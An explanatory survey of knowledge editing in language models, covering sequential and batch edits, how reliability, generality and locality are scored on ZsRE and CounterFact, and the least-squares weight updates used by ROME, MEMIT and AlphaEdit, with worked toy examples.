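# Comparing methods for lifelong and simultaneous knowledge editing in language models: reliability, generality and locality

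## What knowledge editing is and how edits arrive

Knowledge editing, which many papers call model editing, means changing particular facts in a trained neural network while leaving the rest of its behaviour alone. Most of the work concerns large language models. These store facts from their training text in their weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights stay fixed after training, even when the facts change. For example, Keir Starmer left office as British prime minister on 20 July 2026 (UK government, *Keir Starmer's final speech as Prime Minister*, 2026), and Andy Burnham succeeded him the same day (Scripps News, *Andy Burnham officially takes over as Britain's prime minister*, 2026). *UK Politics Explained, Who Holds Power in 2026* (Petrov, 2026) still named Burnham as prime minister in late October. A model whose training text ends before July will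 keep answering "Keir Starmer" until someone intervenes.

Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) explained in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* that retraining a model on corrected text is impractical for a handful of facts, because someone would have to find every passage in the training data that bears on them and then repeat the whole training run. Even then, the model would get the new facts right only about as often as any other fact. Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, put the cost of training LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, at over $2.4 million for a run of 21 days on 2,048 graphics processors.

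Fine-tuning, which here means brief extra training on the new facts alone, takes far less compute but does a lot of damage to the model's other knowledge. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the last block of BERT-Base, a small language model with 110 million weights, on 32 changed facts. It then got 82.5% of those facts right, but its accuracy on the other facts fell from about 50% to 1.1%. Another workaround is a lookup table that overrules the model on listed inputs. Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Editable Neural Networks* that such a table fails when the wording changes. One can also put the new fact in the prompt, as one family of editing methods does. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) objected in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* that a model's answers do not always follow its prompt, though the evidence they cited came from the much weaker models of 2020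 and 2021.

### An edit and its scope

An edit is a request that the model give a new answer to a given prompt. It is written as a pair $(x_e, y_e)$, where the unedited model $f$ gives a different answer, $f(x_e) \neq y_e$. For example, $x_e$ could be "Who is the UK prime minister?" and $y_e$ "Andy Burnham". Some papers write the same request as a subject, a relation and an object (UK, prime minister, Andy Burnham), which suits methods that look for the subject inside the network. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) used the same question for a model from 2019 that might still rank Theresa May above Boris Johnson.

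The scope of an edit, a term from *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, is the set of all inputs whose correct answer changes because of the edit. If an edit changes the UK prime minister from Keir Starmer to Andy Burnham, its scope includes "Who is the UK PM?", "True or false: Keir Starmer is the UK PM" (now "false") and "Andy Burnham is the PM of where?" (now "the UK"). An editor that merely attached Burnham's name to every sentence about Britain would get the last two wrong. "What team does Messi play for?" is out of scope. "Who was the UK prime minister in 2025?" is also out of scope, but it looks so much like the edited prompt that an editor can easily change its answer by mistake.

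The three usual scores test an edit on different prompts: reliability on the edited prompt, generality on its rewordings, and locality on prompts outside the edit's scope. The boundary of that scope is not always clear. Whether the edit covers "Who leads the Labour Party?" depends on how much political background it is taken to include. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that the correct scope may be unknown or ambiguous, and they trained their editor on examples of inputs inside and outside it instead of on a rule.

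### The feed-forward layer as a store of keys and values

Many editing methods rely on an assumption about where a language model stores its facts. A transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which carries information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) noted that the feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of the weights and that few people had asked what they do.

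The layer performs two matrix multiplications. The first, followed by a simple non-linear function, turns the incoming vector into a longer one. The second multiplies that longer vector by a matrix $W$ and brings it back to ordinary size, and the block adds the result to its running state. If the long vector in the middle is the key $k$ and the output is the value $v$, then

$$v = Wk.$$

Geva and colleagues applied the terms "key" and "value" at a smaller scale, treating each hidden neuron as a separate memory. Its key detects a pattern in the text, and its value pushes the prediction towards certain next words. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and showed annotators the training passages that activated each one most strongly. The annotators found at least one recognisable pattern for every key. One key responded to text ending in "substitutes", another to passages about television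 shows. But a typical input activated hundreds of memories per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual memory in it. A fact is therefore unlikely to be stored in a single neuron that an editor could simply overwrite.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) took the coarser view that the formula expresses, which they said departs from the neuron-by-neuron view. They treated the whole matrix $W$ as an associative memory, trained so that $WK \approx V$ for a set of stored keys $K$ and values $V$. The key represents a subject and is read at the last token (word fragment) of its name, while the value carries what the model has stored about that subject. To install Burnham, an editor takes the key for "UK" and finds a new value from which the later layers will produce his name. This account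 of the network is not an established fact, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents knowledge retrieval as "one interpretation" of the layer.

The formula also shows why an edit can change other outputs. The smallest change to $W$ that makes $k$ return a new value $v^*$ is to add $(v^* - Wk)k^\top / (k^\top k)$. For any other key $k'$, the output then moves by the same correction times $k^\top k' / (k^\top k)$. The output for $k'$ stays the same if the two keys are at right angles, but if they overlap, part of the correction meant to store Burnham is also added to the value for $k'$.

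### Where an edit can be kept

Rewriting $W$ is only one of the options. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, sort the editors outside their own family by whether they alter the original weights. Sorting all of them by the place where the edit ends up gives a map of this kind:

- The original weights: ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit pick out layers that seem to hold the fact and solve for a weight change there (locate-then-edit), while MEND, MALMEN and RLEdit train a second network, a hypernetwork, to output the change.
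- A text memory: SERAC keeps each edit as written text outside the model and uses a classifier to decide whether any stored edit bears on a query.
- A codebook of activations: GRACE stores the internal vector that the edited prompt produces at one layer, together with a replacement vector and a radius within which the replacement applies.
- Extra weights: WISE and MEMOIR write edits into a side memory inside the model, and *Transformer-Patcher* (2023) adds a neuron for each mistake.
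- The prompt: IKE places the new fact and some worked examples in front of the question.

### Together, one by one, or in small batches

Suppose that a thousand facts need changing. Simultaneous (or batch) editing applies all thousand in one operation. Sequential editing, also called lifelong editing, applies them one after another, each to the model that the last edit left behind. Mini-batch sequential editing lies between the two, with for instance ten successive batches of a hundred. Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks*, cover all of these with one formula. If $f_{t-1}$ is the current model and $B_t$ the next batch of edits, the editor $KE$ produces

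$$f_t = KE(f_{t-1}, B_t).$$

One batch that contains everything is simultaneous editing, and batches of size one are sequential editing.

Applying edits one by one can give a different model from applying them together. Suppose a toy memory $W$ starts at zero and should return 1 for each of two overlapping keys, $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Solving for both at once gives $W = (1, 0.5)$, which returns 1 for each key. Making the smallest change that fits $k_1$, then the smallest that fits $k_2$, gives $W = (1.24, 0.32)$, which returns 1 for the second key but 1.24 for the first. In the opposite order, the second key's value drifts instead. With thousands of edits, such errors can build up.

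The two regimes also differ in which edits they can accept. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), which introduced MEMIT, excludes contradictory requests from a batch by definition, so no two edits may give the same subject and relation different objects. For example, a batch cannot include both "Keir Starmer" and "Andy Burnham" as answers to the same question. Both edits make sense in a sequence, where the later one should replace the earlier one. Mazzia and colleagues nevertheless apply the no-conflict condition to successive edits too, so their formal treatment excludes a case that comes up constantly in real news.

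How much the order of edits matters depends on where the method stores them. It should matter little for SERAC, which stores the edits as text and so holds the same texts however they arrived. Mitchell and colleagues define the scope of $k$ edits as the union of the individual scopes, whether the edits come "in sequence or simultaneously". Order matters more for GRACE. When a new edit falls close to an old one with the same answer, GRACE widens the radius of the old entry instead of adding a new one, so whichever edit came first sets the centre.

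Methods that rewrite the weights degrade most when edits arrive one at a time. Liu and colleagues tested MEMIT and AlphaEdit with single and batch edits on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights, using CounterFact, a test set of deliberately false facts. When edits were made one at a time, both methods had failed after about 2,000 edits, and the model's general language ability had deteriorated too. Batch editing still worked at 10,000 edits.

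The standard sequential forms of MEMIT and AlphaEdit do not reproduce the batch solution, but a sequential rule can. Liu and colleagues derived one that matches the batch solution at every step and extends to mini-batches. It keeps the original weights for reference and a running summary of all the keys so far. After 10,000 single edits with this rule, Qwen3-8B still gave the new answer to 91.3% of the edited CounterFact prompts, but to only 49.0% of the rewordings. The proof covers one edited layer, or several layers with independent objectives. MEMIT normally spreads an edit over several layers, where changing an early layer alters the keys in later ones, so the rule can depart from the batch result there. Rounding errors can also propagate from step to step.

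### From single edits to streams of thousands

The field began with isolated corrections. In 2020 Sinitsin and colleagues trained image classifiers and translation systems so that a few steps of gradient descent could later repair one error. They tested 1,000 edits on an image classifier, but the edits were independent, and they stated that their setup was not sequential. A large number of edits in an early paper can therefore mean that each edit started again from the original model. The same year, Zhu and colleagues edited facts in language models, changing between 32 and 2,048 at once, and found that accuracy fell as the number rose.

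Researchers then focused on making single edits well. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, defined knowledge editing as a task, citing outdated heads of state as one motive, and trained a hypernetwork to correct a fact without disturbing the model's other knowledge. Later in 2021, MEND applied hypernetworks to models with more than 10 billion weights. Early in 2022, ROME calculated the weight change for a single fact directly. SERAC handled up to 75 edits. In October 2022, the MEMIT paper described earlier work as typically limited to a few dozen facts, which is fair to the hypernetworks and ROME but overlooks the 2,048 facts edited by Zhu and colleagues.

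MEMIT put 10,000 facts into GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, in one operation. The facts came from ZsRE, a set of real question-answer pairs, and the edited model gave the requested answer 96.7% of the time. ROME had scored 99.8% on single ZsRE edits to a smaller model, but after 10,000 edits in a row on GPT-J it scored 21.0%, below the 26.4% that GPT-J scored without editing. Accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 0.9%. Plain fine-tuning, at 69.6%, did better than ROME or MEND. These results show that a method can be nearly perfect on one edit and still fail after many. But because MEMIT made its edits all at once and ROME made them one at a time, the comparison cannot separate the effect of how the edits arrived from the effect of the method.

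Hartvigsen and colleagues defined lifelong editing as editing the same model hundreds to thousands of times in a row without losing its original abilities or its earlier fixes. After 1,000 ZsRE edits to a T5 model with 60 million weights, their method, GRACE, scored 0.96 on the past edits (F1, a measure of word overlap with the right answer) and 0.69 on the model's original test questions, where the unedited model had scored 0.72. In January 2023, *Transformer-Patcher* formally defined a similar problem, in which each correction starts from the model that the previous one produced. By November 2026, Liu and colleagues had set their sequences at 10,000 edits, one per step, on models of at most 8 billion weights.

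## How reliability, generality and locality are scored

Papers on lifelong editing usually report reliability, generality and locality as three numbers between 0 and 1. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, which introduced the side-memory method of that name, define them for a model that has received $T$ edits:

$$\text{Rel} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\big(f_{\Theta_T}(x_e^t) = y_e^t\big)$$

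$$\text{Gen} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\big(f_{\Theta_T}(x_{e'}^t) = y_e^t\big)$$

$$\text{Loc} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\big(f_{\Theta_T}(x_{loc}^t) = f_{\Theta_0}(x_{loc}^t)\big)$$

Here $f_{\Theta_0}$ is the model before any editing and $f_{\Theta_T}$ is the model after the last edit. Edit $t$ comes with the edited prompt $x_e^t$, a rewording of it $x_{e'}^t$, an unrelated prompt $x_{loc}^t$ and the new answer $y_e^t$. $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so each score is the share of prompts that pass.

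The locality formula compares the edited model's answer with the unedited model's answer, not with the correct one. If the unedited model wrongly gives "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, the edited model passes only if it still gives "Sydney".

### A worked example

Suppose two editors each make the same four edits. One edit changes the answer to "Who is the UK prime minister?" to "Andy Burnham". Its rewording is "Who heads the British government?" and its unrelated prompt is "What is the capital of Chile?". Each of the other three edits also has its own question, rewording and unrelated prompt, so there are twelve tests for each editor.

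| | Editor A | Editor B |
|---|---|---|
| Edited prompts that get the new answer | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Rewordings that get the new answer | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Unrelated prompts that keep the old answer | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Reliability, generality, locality | 1.00, 0.00, 1.00 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.50 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Both editors pass eight of twelve tests. But editor A has only memorised four exact strings, so the edited model still names the old prime minister when the question is worded differently. Editor B has learned most of the facts but has also changed half of the unrelated answers.

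A simple average can hide one very low score. In the WISE experiments, after 1,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, GRACE scored 0.93 for reliability, 0.08 for generality and 1.00 for locality, averaging 0.67. A batch version of MEMIT scored 0.69, 0.65 and 0.62, averaging 0.65. The ROME paper instead combines its scores with the harmonic mean, which is 3 divided by the sum of the three reciprocals, so one very low score pulls the result down. By that rule GRACE would get 0.21 and MEMIT 0.65.

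### ZsRE and CounterFact

ZsRE (short for zero-shot relation extraction) began in 2017 as a reading-comprehension dataset, and De Cao and colleagues later adapted it for editing. Wang and colleagues give this sample record:

- Edit: "Which continent is Berkner Island in?", new answer "South America"
- Rewording: "On which continent is Berkner Island located?", same answer
- Unrelated prompt: "who gets the golden boot if its a tie?", answer "shared"

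Berkner Island lies off Antarctica, so this edit would make a model's answer wrong. The questions in ZsRE are real, but some experiments use false answers. Tan, Zhang and Fu (2023) introduced MALMEN in *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning*. They used the correct answers, as the ROME and MEMIT papers had, and pointed out that the earlier hypernetwork papers had not.

The unrelated prompts also vary. The WISE and MALMEN experiments take them from Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into Google. The ROME and MEMIT experiments take them at random from other ZsRE records. Two papers can therefore both report "locality on ZsRE" even though they tested different questions.

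Meng and colleagues built CounterFact because they considered ZsRE too easy. Earlier work had found that standard editing tests often asked for answers that the model already rated as likely. CounterFact contains 21,919 false facts that start out with low probability compared with the true ones. In a sample record, which Meng and colleagues print in full in the MEMIT paper, the subject is Percy Snow, an American football player:

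- Edit: "Percy Snow, the", to continue with "goaltender" instead of the true "linebacker"
- Rewording (one of two): "Percy Snow plays in the position of", after an irrelevant sentence about the Indomalayan realm
- Neighbourhood prompt (one of ten): "Mike Curtis plays in the position of", still "linebacker"

The neighbourhood prompts replace random unrelated questions. Meng and colleagues found the neighbours by searching Wikidata, a public database of facts, for other subjects with the same relation and the same true answer. For an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, the neighbours could include the Louvre. They reasoned that such subjects have similar internal representations (overlapping keys, in the terms of the previous section), so a change to one is more likely to affect the other.

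### Testing after each edit or after the last

The WISE formulas score every edit on $f_{\Theta_T}$, the model after the last edit, so the first edit must still work after all the later ones. A more lenient test would check each edit before the next one is made. In the toy memory from the previous section, the second edit spoiled the first, so reliability would be 100% if each edit were tested immediately but 50% if both were tested at the end.

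Hartvigsen and colleagues distinguish edit success, the score on an edit when it is made, from edit retention rate, the score on all past edits. They also plotted scores throughout the sequence of edits, which shows when an editor starts to fail. In one experiment, they edited GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, to replace 1,392 false sentences. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the correct text a higher probability. ROME was competitive early in the sequence, but by the end its perplexity on the edited sentences was 103.8, not far below the 132.7 measured before editing. GRACE's was 7.1.

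### Unchanged answers or correct answers

Locality in the WISE sense measures agreement with the unedited model. In the SERAC paper, Mitchell and colleagues measure drawdown, the share of out-of-scope prompts on which the edited and unedited models disagree. A perfect editor therefore scores 0, and locality is 1 minus drawdown. An appendix to the ROME paper uses "drawdown" differently, counting only facts that the model used to get right and now gets wrong.

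Other papers measure accuracy against the true answers. Hartvigsen and colleagues' test retention rate is the edited model's score on test data from its original task, which for their question-answering model was 1,000 items from Natural Questions. Tan and colleagues define locality success as the share of unrelated prompts for which the true answer is the model's top choice. After 8,192 edits to GPT-J, MALMEN scored 25.1% on this measure. This is far below WISE's locality of 1.00, but GPT-J does not know most of these answers even without edits. In the MEMIT experiments, which used different unrelated questions, unedited GPT-J got only 27.0% right.

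| Score | What it measures | Out-of-scope prompts | Unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locality, Wang and colleagues | Same answer as before | Natural Questions | 1.00 |
| Drawdown, Mitchell and colleagues | Different answer from before (lower is better) | Random or similar questions | 0 |
| Test retention rate, Hartvigsen and colleagues | Word overlap with the true answer | Natural Questions | 0.72 (T5) |
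| ZsRE specificity, Meng and colleagues | True answer is the top choice | Random ZsRE questions | 27.0% (GPT-J) |
| CounterFact neighbourhood success, Meng and colleagues | True answer is more probable than the edit's new answer | Subjects that share the old answer | 83.5% (GPT-J) |

Accuracy can also hide changes. If an edit turns one wrong answer into another, accuracy stays the same, and if it happens to turn a wrong answer into a right one, accuracy goes up, although the editor should have left both answers alone. Measuring agreement with the old output detects both changes, but a strict text comparison also penalises a harmless change from "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" to "MIT".

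Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, propose comparing the model's next-token probabilities at the end of the question before and after the edit. The comparison needs no reference answer and detects small shifts as well as large ones.

### Random and closely related prompts

Most random prompts are too unrelated to the edit to reveal whether it has changed answers to nearby questions. For example, an editing method that made the model answer "Andy Burnham" to every question about British politics would still pass a locality test about golden boots.

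Mitchell and colleagues built an easy and a harder version of their question-answering test, called QA and QA-hard. QA uses rewordings from ZsRE and random out-of-scope questions. QA-hard uses out-of-scope questions that resemble the edit. A small text model turns each question into a vector, and questions whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the edit's are more likely to be chosen. In one example, the edit changes how the ship USS Lawrence is classified, and the out-of-scope prompt is the same question about USS Sumner. QA-hard also has harder in-scope prompts, such as true-or-false questions.

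With ten simultaneous edits to T5-large, a model with 770 million weights, drawdown rose from 0.054 to 0.109 for fine-tuning and from 0.187 to 0.255 for MEND. Drawdown also rose from 0.051 to 0.132 for a simple lookup cache, which returned the stored answer whenever a query's internal state was close to an edited prompt's. The cache's success on in-scope prompts fell from 0.944 to 0.515, which is unsurprising because a stored ship class cannot answer a true-or-false question. SERAC's drawdown rose from 0.009 to 0.028, so it remained far more selective than the other three methods.

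The ROME paper found an even larger gap between its two datasets. After single edits to GPT-2 XL, every editor scored between 23.2% and 24.9% on ZsRE's unrelated facts, compared with 24.2% for the unedited model, so this test showed little or no damage. On CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, the unedited model scored 78.1%, ROME 75.4%, MEND 37.9%, and a version of MEND trained on CounterFact 5.5%. Meng and colleagues concluded that ZsRE's specificity score is not sensitive to damage. The choice of prompts probably accounts for much of the gap, but not all of it can be attributed to the prompts, because the two datasets also use different rules for what counts as correct.

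CounterFact also has a gap, because it does not test whether an edit changes other facts about the same subject, such as Percy Snow's birthplace. *UNIEDIT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts locality prompts by what they share with the edit, and for CounterFact it lists only prompts that share the edit's relation. An editor could therefore overwrite everything the model stores about Percy Snow and still get a perfect neighbourhood score.

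### Tokens, whole answers and teacher forcing

Many experiments give partial credit, although the equals sign in the WISE formulas suggests that an answer is either right or wrong. Under token match, an answer's score is the share of its tokens that the model predicts correctly. Under whole-answer match, a single wrong token makes the answer wrong.

Token match usually comes with teacher forcing, in which the evaluator supplies the correct earlier tokens at each step, whatever the model predicted. Suppose an edit should change a scientist's employer to "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", and suppose it fails, so that the model left to itself would still write "Stanford University". Treating each word as one token, the test runs as follows:

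| Step | Supplied after the question | Model's top choice | Target | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | Stanford | Massachusetts | no |
| 2 | Massachusetts | Institute | Institute | yes |
| 3 | Massachusetts Institute | of | of | yes |
| 4 | Massachusetts Institute of | Technology | Technology | yes |

The failed edit scores 75% because, once the evaluator has supplied "Massachusetts", the model can complete the name from general familiarity with English, almost regardless of the scientist. In free generation, the model's own "Stanford" would have become the input to step 2, and none of the four tokens would have matched. Token match can give a wrong answer a high score even without teacher forcing, since "Illinois Institute of Technology" also matches three of the four tokens.

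Liu and colleagues measured how much credit token match under teacher forcing gives for facts a model does not know. They put 2,000 of ZsRE's locality questions to an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had another language model judge whether its answers agreed with the dataset's. Only about 33% did. Token match was 40.6% on those questions and 37.6% on the other 67%, where the model did not have the fact. Because the score differs by only three points between known and unknown facts, it is a poor measure of whether an edit has preserved knowledge. Whole-answer match gave too little credit. Even where the judge found agreement, only 0.5% of the answers matched the reference string, because a chat model can phrase a correct answer in many ways.

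Teacher forcing inflates partial scores, but it makes no difference to a strict whole-answer match if the model always writes its most probable token. When every token matches, the evaluator has supplied the same text the model would have written. The text after the answer can still be wrong. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that the usual procedure, for which they cite the WISE paper among others, cuts the output at the length of the target answer. If the target is "Andy Burnham", a model that writes "Andy Burnham is the president of France" passes because only the first two words are scored.

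Yang and colleagues replaced this procedure with one closer to ordinary use. They put task instructions before the question, let the model write until it produced a stopping signal such as a full stop or a line break, and had another language model judge the result. On their question set, QAEdit, average reliability for single edits fell from about 96% to 39%.

### Comparing the probabilities of two answers

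CounterFact experiments commonly compare probabilities instead of using either form of matching. An edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the true one, and a neighbourhood prompt passes if the true answer still has the higher probability. In the Percy Snow example, the edit counts as a success if "goaltender" has a probability of 2% and "linebacker" 1%, even if the model would write "quarterback". The neighbourhood test has the same weakness. If the edited model now calls Mike Curtis a quarterback, the prompt about him still passes as long as "linebacker" is more probable than "goaltender".

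The ROME paper reports how often an edited model gives the new answer a higher probability than the true one, and also the average gap between the two probabilities. When prompts were reworded, GPT-2 XL edited with MEND favored the new answer in 65.4% of cases, but the average gap was only 12.2 percentage points. With ROME, the figures were 96.4% and 62.7 points.

The comparison can also give a badly damaged model a higher score than an intact one. A model that has lost all knowledge of both answers would be right about half the time by chance. After 10,000 consecutive ROME edits, GPT-J scored 50.2% on edited prompts, 50.4% on rewordings and 50.2% on neighbourhood prompts. The harmonic mean of these scores was 50.3, more than twice the 22.4 of the unedited GPT-J.

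Such failures show up in generated text. Meng and colleagues had each edited model continue prompts about the edited subjects, then measured how varied the word sequences were and how closely the text resembled Wikipedia articles about subjects that really have the new property. After 10,000 edits with ROME, GPT-J scored 3.3 for resemblance, against 29.4 for the unedited model. Fine-tuning on the same facts scored well on probability comparisons, with 99.4% on edited prompts and 77.0% on rewordings, but the variety score of the model's text fell from 622 to 294. Meng and colleagues described this as complete generation failure.

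### Reading generality against the unedited model

In the WISE setup, LLaMA-2-7B has a generality score of 0.36 on ZsRE before any edits, and Mistral-7B scores 0.39. A score of 0.36 after editing therefore does not show that the editor carried 36% of its edits over to new wordings. The unedited model may know some of the requested answers. Much of the 0.36 could also be partial credit from token match, given that Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 37.6% on facts it did not have.

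Some results read differently once they are compared with the unedited model's starting score of 0.36. After one edit to LLaMA-2-7B, GRACE had a generality of 0.36, so the edit appears to have done nothing for reworded questions. After 1,000 edits, GRACE scored 0.08, which is worse than the unedited model, while WISE scored 0.72, a gain of 0.36 out of a possible 0.64. These comparisons assume that the unedited model scores about the same on rewordings as on the edited prompts. This was true in the ROME experiments, where unedited GPT-2 XL scored 22.2% on ZsRE prompts and 21.3% on their rewordings.

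The same check identifies editors that do nothing. In the GRACE experiments, Defer, a method similar to SERAC, scored 0.31 on the edits and 0.72 on the original test data after 1,000 edits, exactly the same as the unedited T5. Its average of 0.52 was still twice that of MEND, which had damaged the model. When MEND applied 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J at once, it barely changed the model, so it kept a neighbourhood score of 83.0%, higher than MEMIT's 73.7%.

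CounterFact reduces the problem by using false answers as the editing targets, although the unedited GPT-J still prefers the false answer on 17.7% of the rewordings. Yang and colleagues dealt with it more directly in QAEdit by scoring each model only on questions it had answered incorrectly before editing.

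## Editing weights by least squares: ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit find a new value for a fact's key, then solve for the change to $W$, the matrix that turns keys into values. They differ mainly in how they balance storing the new fact against preserving what the layer already stores.

### Turning a fact into a key and a target value

The user must first choose which layers to edit. For ROME, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing. They added random noise to a prompt so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored its internal states piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. The feed-forward layers that mattered most were those in the early and middle part of the network, when processing the last token of the subject's name. ROME edits one such layer, while MEMIT edits a range of them, layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J.

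It is doubtful that tracing finds the best layers to edit. Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues (2026), in *LOKI*, point out that in the original experiments ten neighbouring layers were restored at once and the effect was attributed to the middle one. Instead of tracing, Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, made 1,000 separate edits at each layer of Llama-3-8B and found that layer 1 (counting from 0 to 31) worked best. The LOKI editor, which chooses layers anew for each edit, mostly picked late layers in a closely related model.

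To get the key, MEMIT places the subject's name after several random snippets of text and averages the vectors that enter $W$ at the last token of the name. Averaging makes the key depend less on any one context.

To find the target value, MEMIT freezes all weights and adds an adjustable vector $\delta$ to the model's running state at the same token. Gradient descent then changes $\delta$ until the model gives "Andy Burnham" a high probability after a prompt such as "The prime minister of the UK is", again with random text in front. Adding $\delta$ changes the running state from $h$ to $z = h + \delta$, which makes the later layers produce the new answer. The layer's output must therefore change from $Wk$ to a new value $v^*$, and the difference $r = v^* - Wk$ is called the residual.

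Because the key comes from the subject, the edit works in only one direction. In an example from Meng and colleagues, a model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from the same fact stated the other way round, so changing both takes two edits. An edit to the UK's prime minister may also leave the answer to "Andy Burnham is the PM of where?" unchanged.

### One weight change for many facts

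Suppose the matrix $K_1$ holds the keys of all the new facts and $V_1$ their target values. $K_0$ holds keys for existing knowledge, and $V_0 = W_0K_0$ holds the values that the unedited weights $W_0$ return for them. MEMIT looks for the weights that fit both sets with the smallest total squared error:

$$\min_{W}\; \|WK_0 - V_0\|^2 + \|WK_1 - V_1\|^2.$$

The first term penalises changes to old knowledge and the second penalises errors in the new facts. Write the solution as $W_0 + \Delta$ and set the derivative to zero. The terms in $V_0$ cancel, because the old weights already return those values, which leaves

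$$\Delta\,(K_0K_0^\top + K_1K_1^\top) = (V_1 - W_0K_1)K_1^\top.$$

With $R = V_1 - W_0K_1$ for the residuals and $C_0 = K_0K_0^\top$, the answer is

$$\Delta = RK_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}.$$

The keys a model learned in training are unknown, but the formula requires only $C_0$, which measures how strongly those keys use each direction. Meng and colleagues estimate it by running ordinary text through the model, averaging $kk^\top$ and multiplying by a constant $\lambda$, typically 15,000. Eskandar and colleagues put the time for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at roughly 56 hours on one A100 graphics processor, but the user has to do this only once per model. MALMEN, a hypernetwork method, uses the same kind of equation to merge many predicted changes.

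The constant $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between old and new knowledge. When Yoon and colleagues edited Llama-3-8B in batches of 1,024 CounterFact facts, a $\lambda$ of 50,000 gave 97.7% success on the edited prompts and 73.2% on neighbourhood prompts. Raising $\lambda$ to a million increased success on neighbourhood prompts to 87.6% but reduced it on edited prompts to 33.2%.

MEMIT spreads each change over several layers so that no single matrix has to change much. In GPT-J, layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap between $h$ and $z$, layer 4 closes a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest. Changing layer 3 also changes the keys that reach layer 4, so MEMIT recomputes the keys after each layer's update.

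### How one edit can undo another

In the earlier two-weight memory, a second edit moved the first answer from 1 to 1.24. The error can be much larger when two similar keys should return different values. Start again with $W = (0, 0)$ and ask the key $(1, 0)$ to return 1. The smallest change that does this gives $W = (1, 0)$. Now ask a second key, $(0.8, 0.6)$, to return 0. The memory currently returns 0.8 for it, so the smallest correction is $-0.8 \times (0.8, 0.6) = (-0.64, -0.48)$, which leaves

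$$W = (0.36, -0.48).$$

The second key now returns 0, but the answer for the first key has fallen from 1 to 0.36. Solving for both keys together gives $W = (1, -1.33)$, which returns 1 for the first key and 0 for the second.

The joint solution has larger weights, with a length of 1.67 instead of 0.6, and the weights grow as the keys become more alike. If the second key were $(0.99, 0.14)$, the joint solution would be about $(1, -7)$, which would badly distort the value of any unrelated key that points partly in the second direction. An exact fit to thousands of overlapping keys is therefore not always desirable.

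### Exact fits and protected directions

ROME edits one fact at a time and insists on an exact fit. It minimises the damage to old knowledge, $\|WK_0 - V_0\|$, subject to $Wk = v^*$. The solution is

$$\Delta = r\,\frac{k^\top C_0^{-1}}{k^\top C_0^{-1}k}.$$

If old keys used all directions equally, this would be the smallest-change rule from the example. When they don't, $C_0^{-1}$ shifts the change towards directions that old keys seldom use. A later method, EMMET, extends the exact fit to batches.

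*AlphaEdit* (2024) introduced a method that instead puts the old knowledge first. It decomposes $C_0$ to find the directions that old keys do not use, known as the null space, and builds a matrix $P$ that removes everything else from a vector. The change it adds is $\Delta P$, not $\Delta$. For an old key $k_0$, $Pk_0$ is close to zero, so $\Delta Pk_0$ is too, and the old output stays almost the same. In the notation above, AlphaEdit minimises

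$$\|(W + \Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2,$$

where $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits. The second term keeps the change small, and the third protects the earlier edits. In practice old keys may use every direction at least a little, so AlphaEdit counts a direction as unused if its use falls below a threshold. The protection is therefore approximate.

The two-weight memory shows the difference. Suppose the first edit gave $W = (1, 0)$ and old text uses the first direction ten times as heavily as the second, so $C_0$ has 1 and 0.1 on its diagonal. The second edit must again make $(0.8, 0.6)$ return 0. For AlphaEdit, we treat the second direction as unused and omit the penalty on size.

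| Rule for the second edit | Edited key (0.8, 0.6), target 0 | Earlier key (1, 0), was 1 | Rare key (0, 1), was 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | 0 | 0.36 | −0.48 |
| ROME | 0 | 0.85 | −1.13 |
| MEMIT | 0.15 | 0.88 | −0.92 |
| AlphaEdit | 0 | 1.00 | −1.33 |

MEMIT leaves a small error in the new fact to protect the old one. AlphaEdit protects the common direction completely, but it moves the rare key further than any other rule. Knowledge that seldom appears in the sample text used to estimate $C_0$ could be damaged in the same way.

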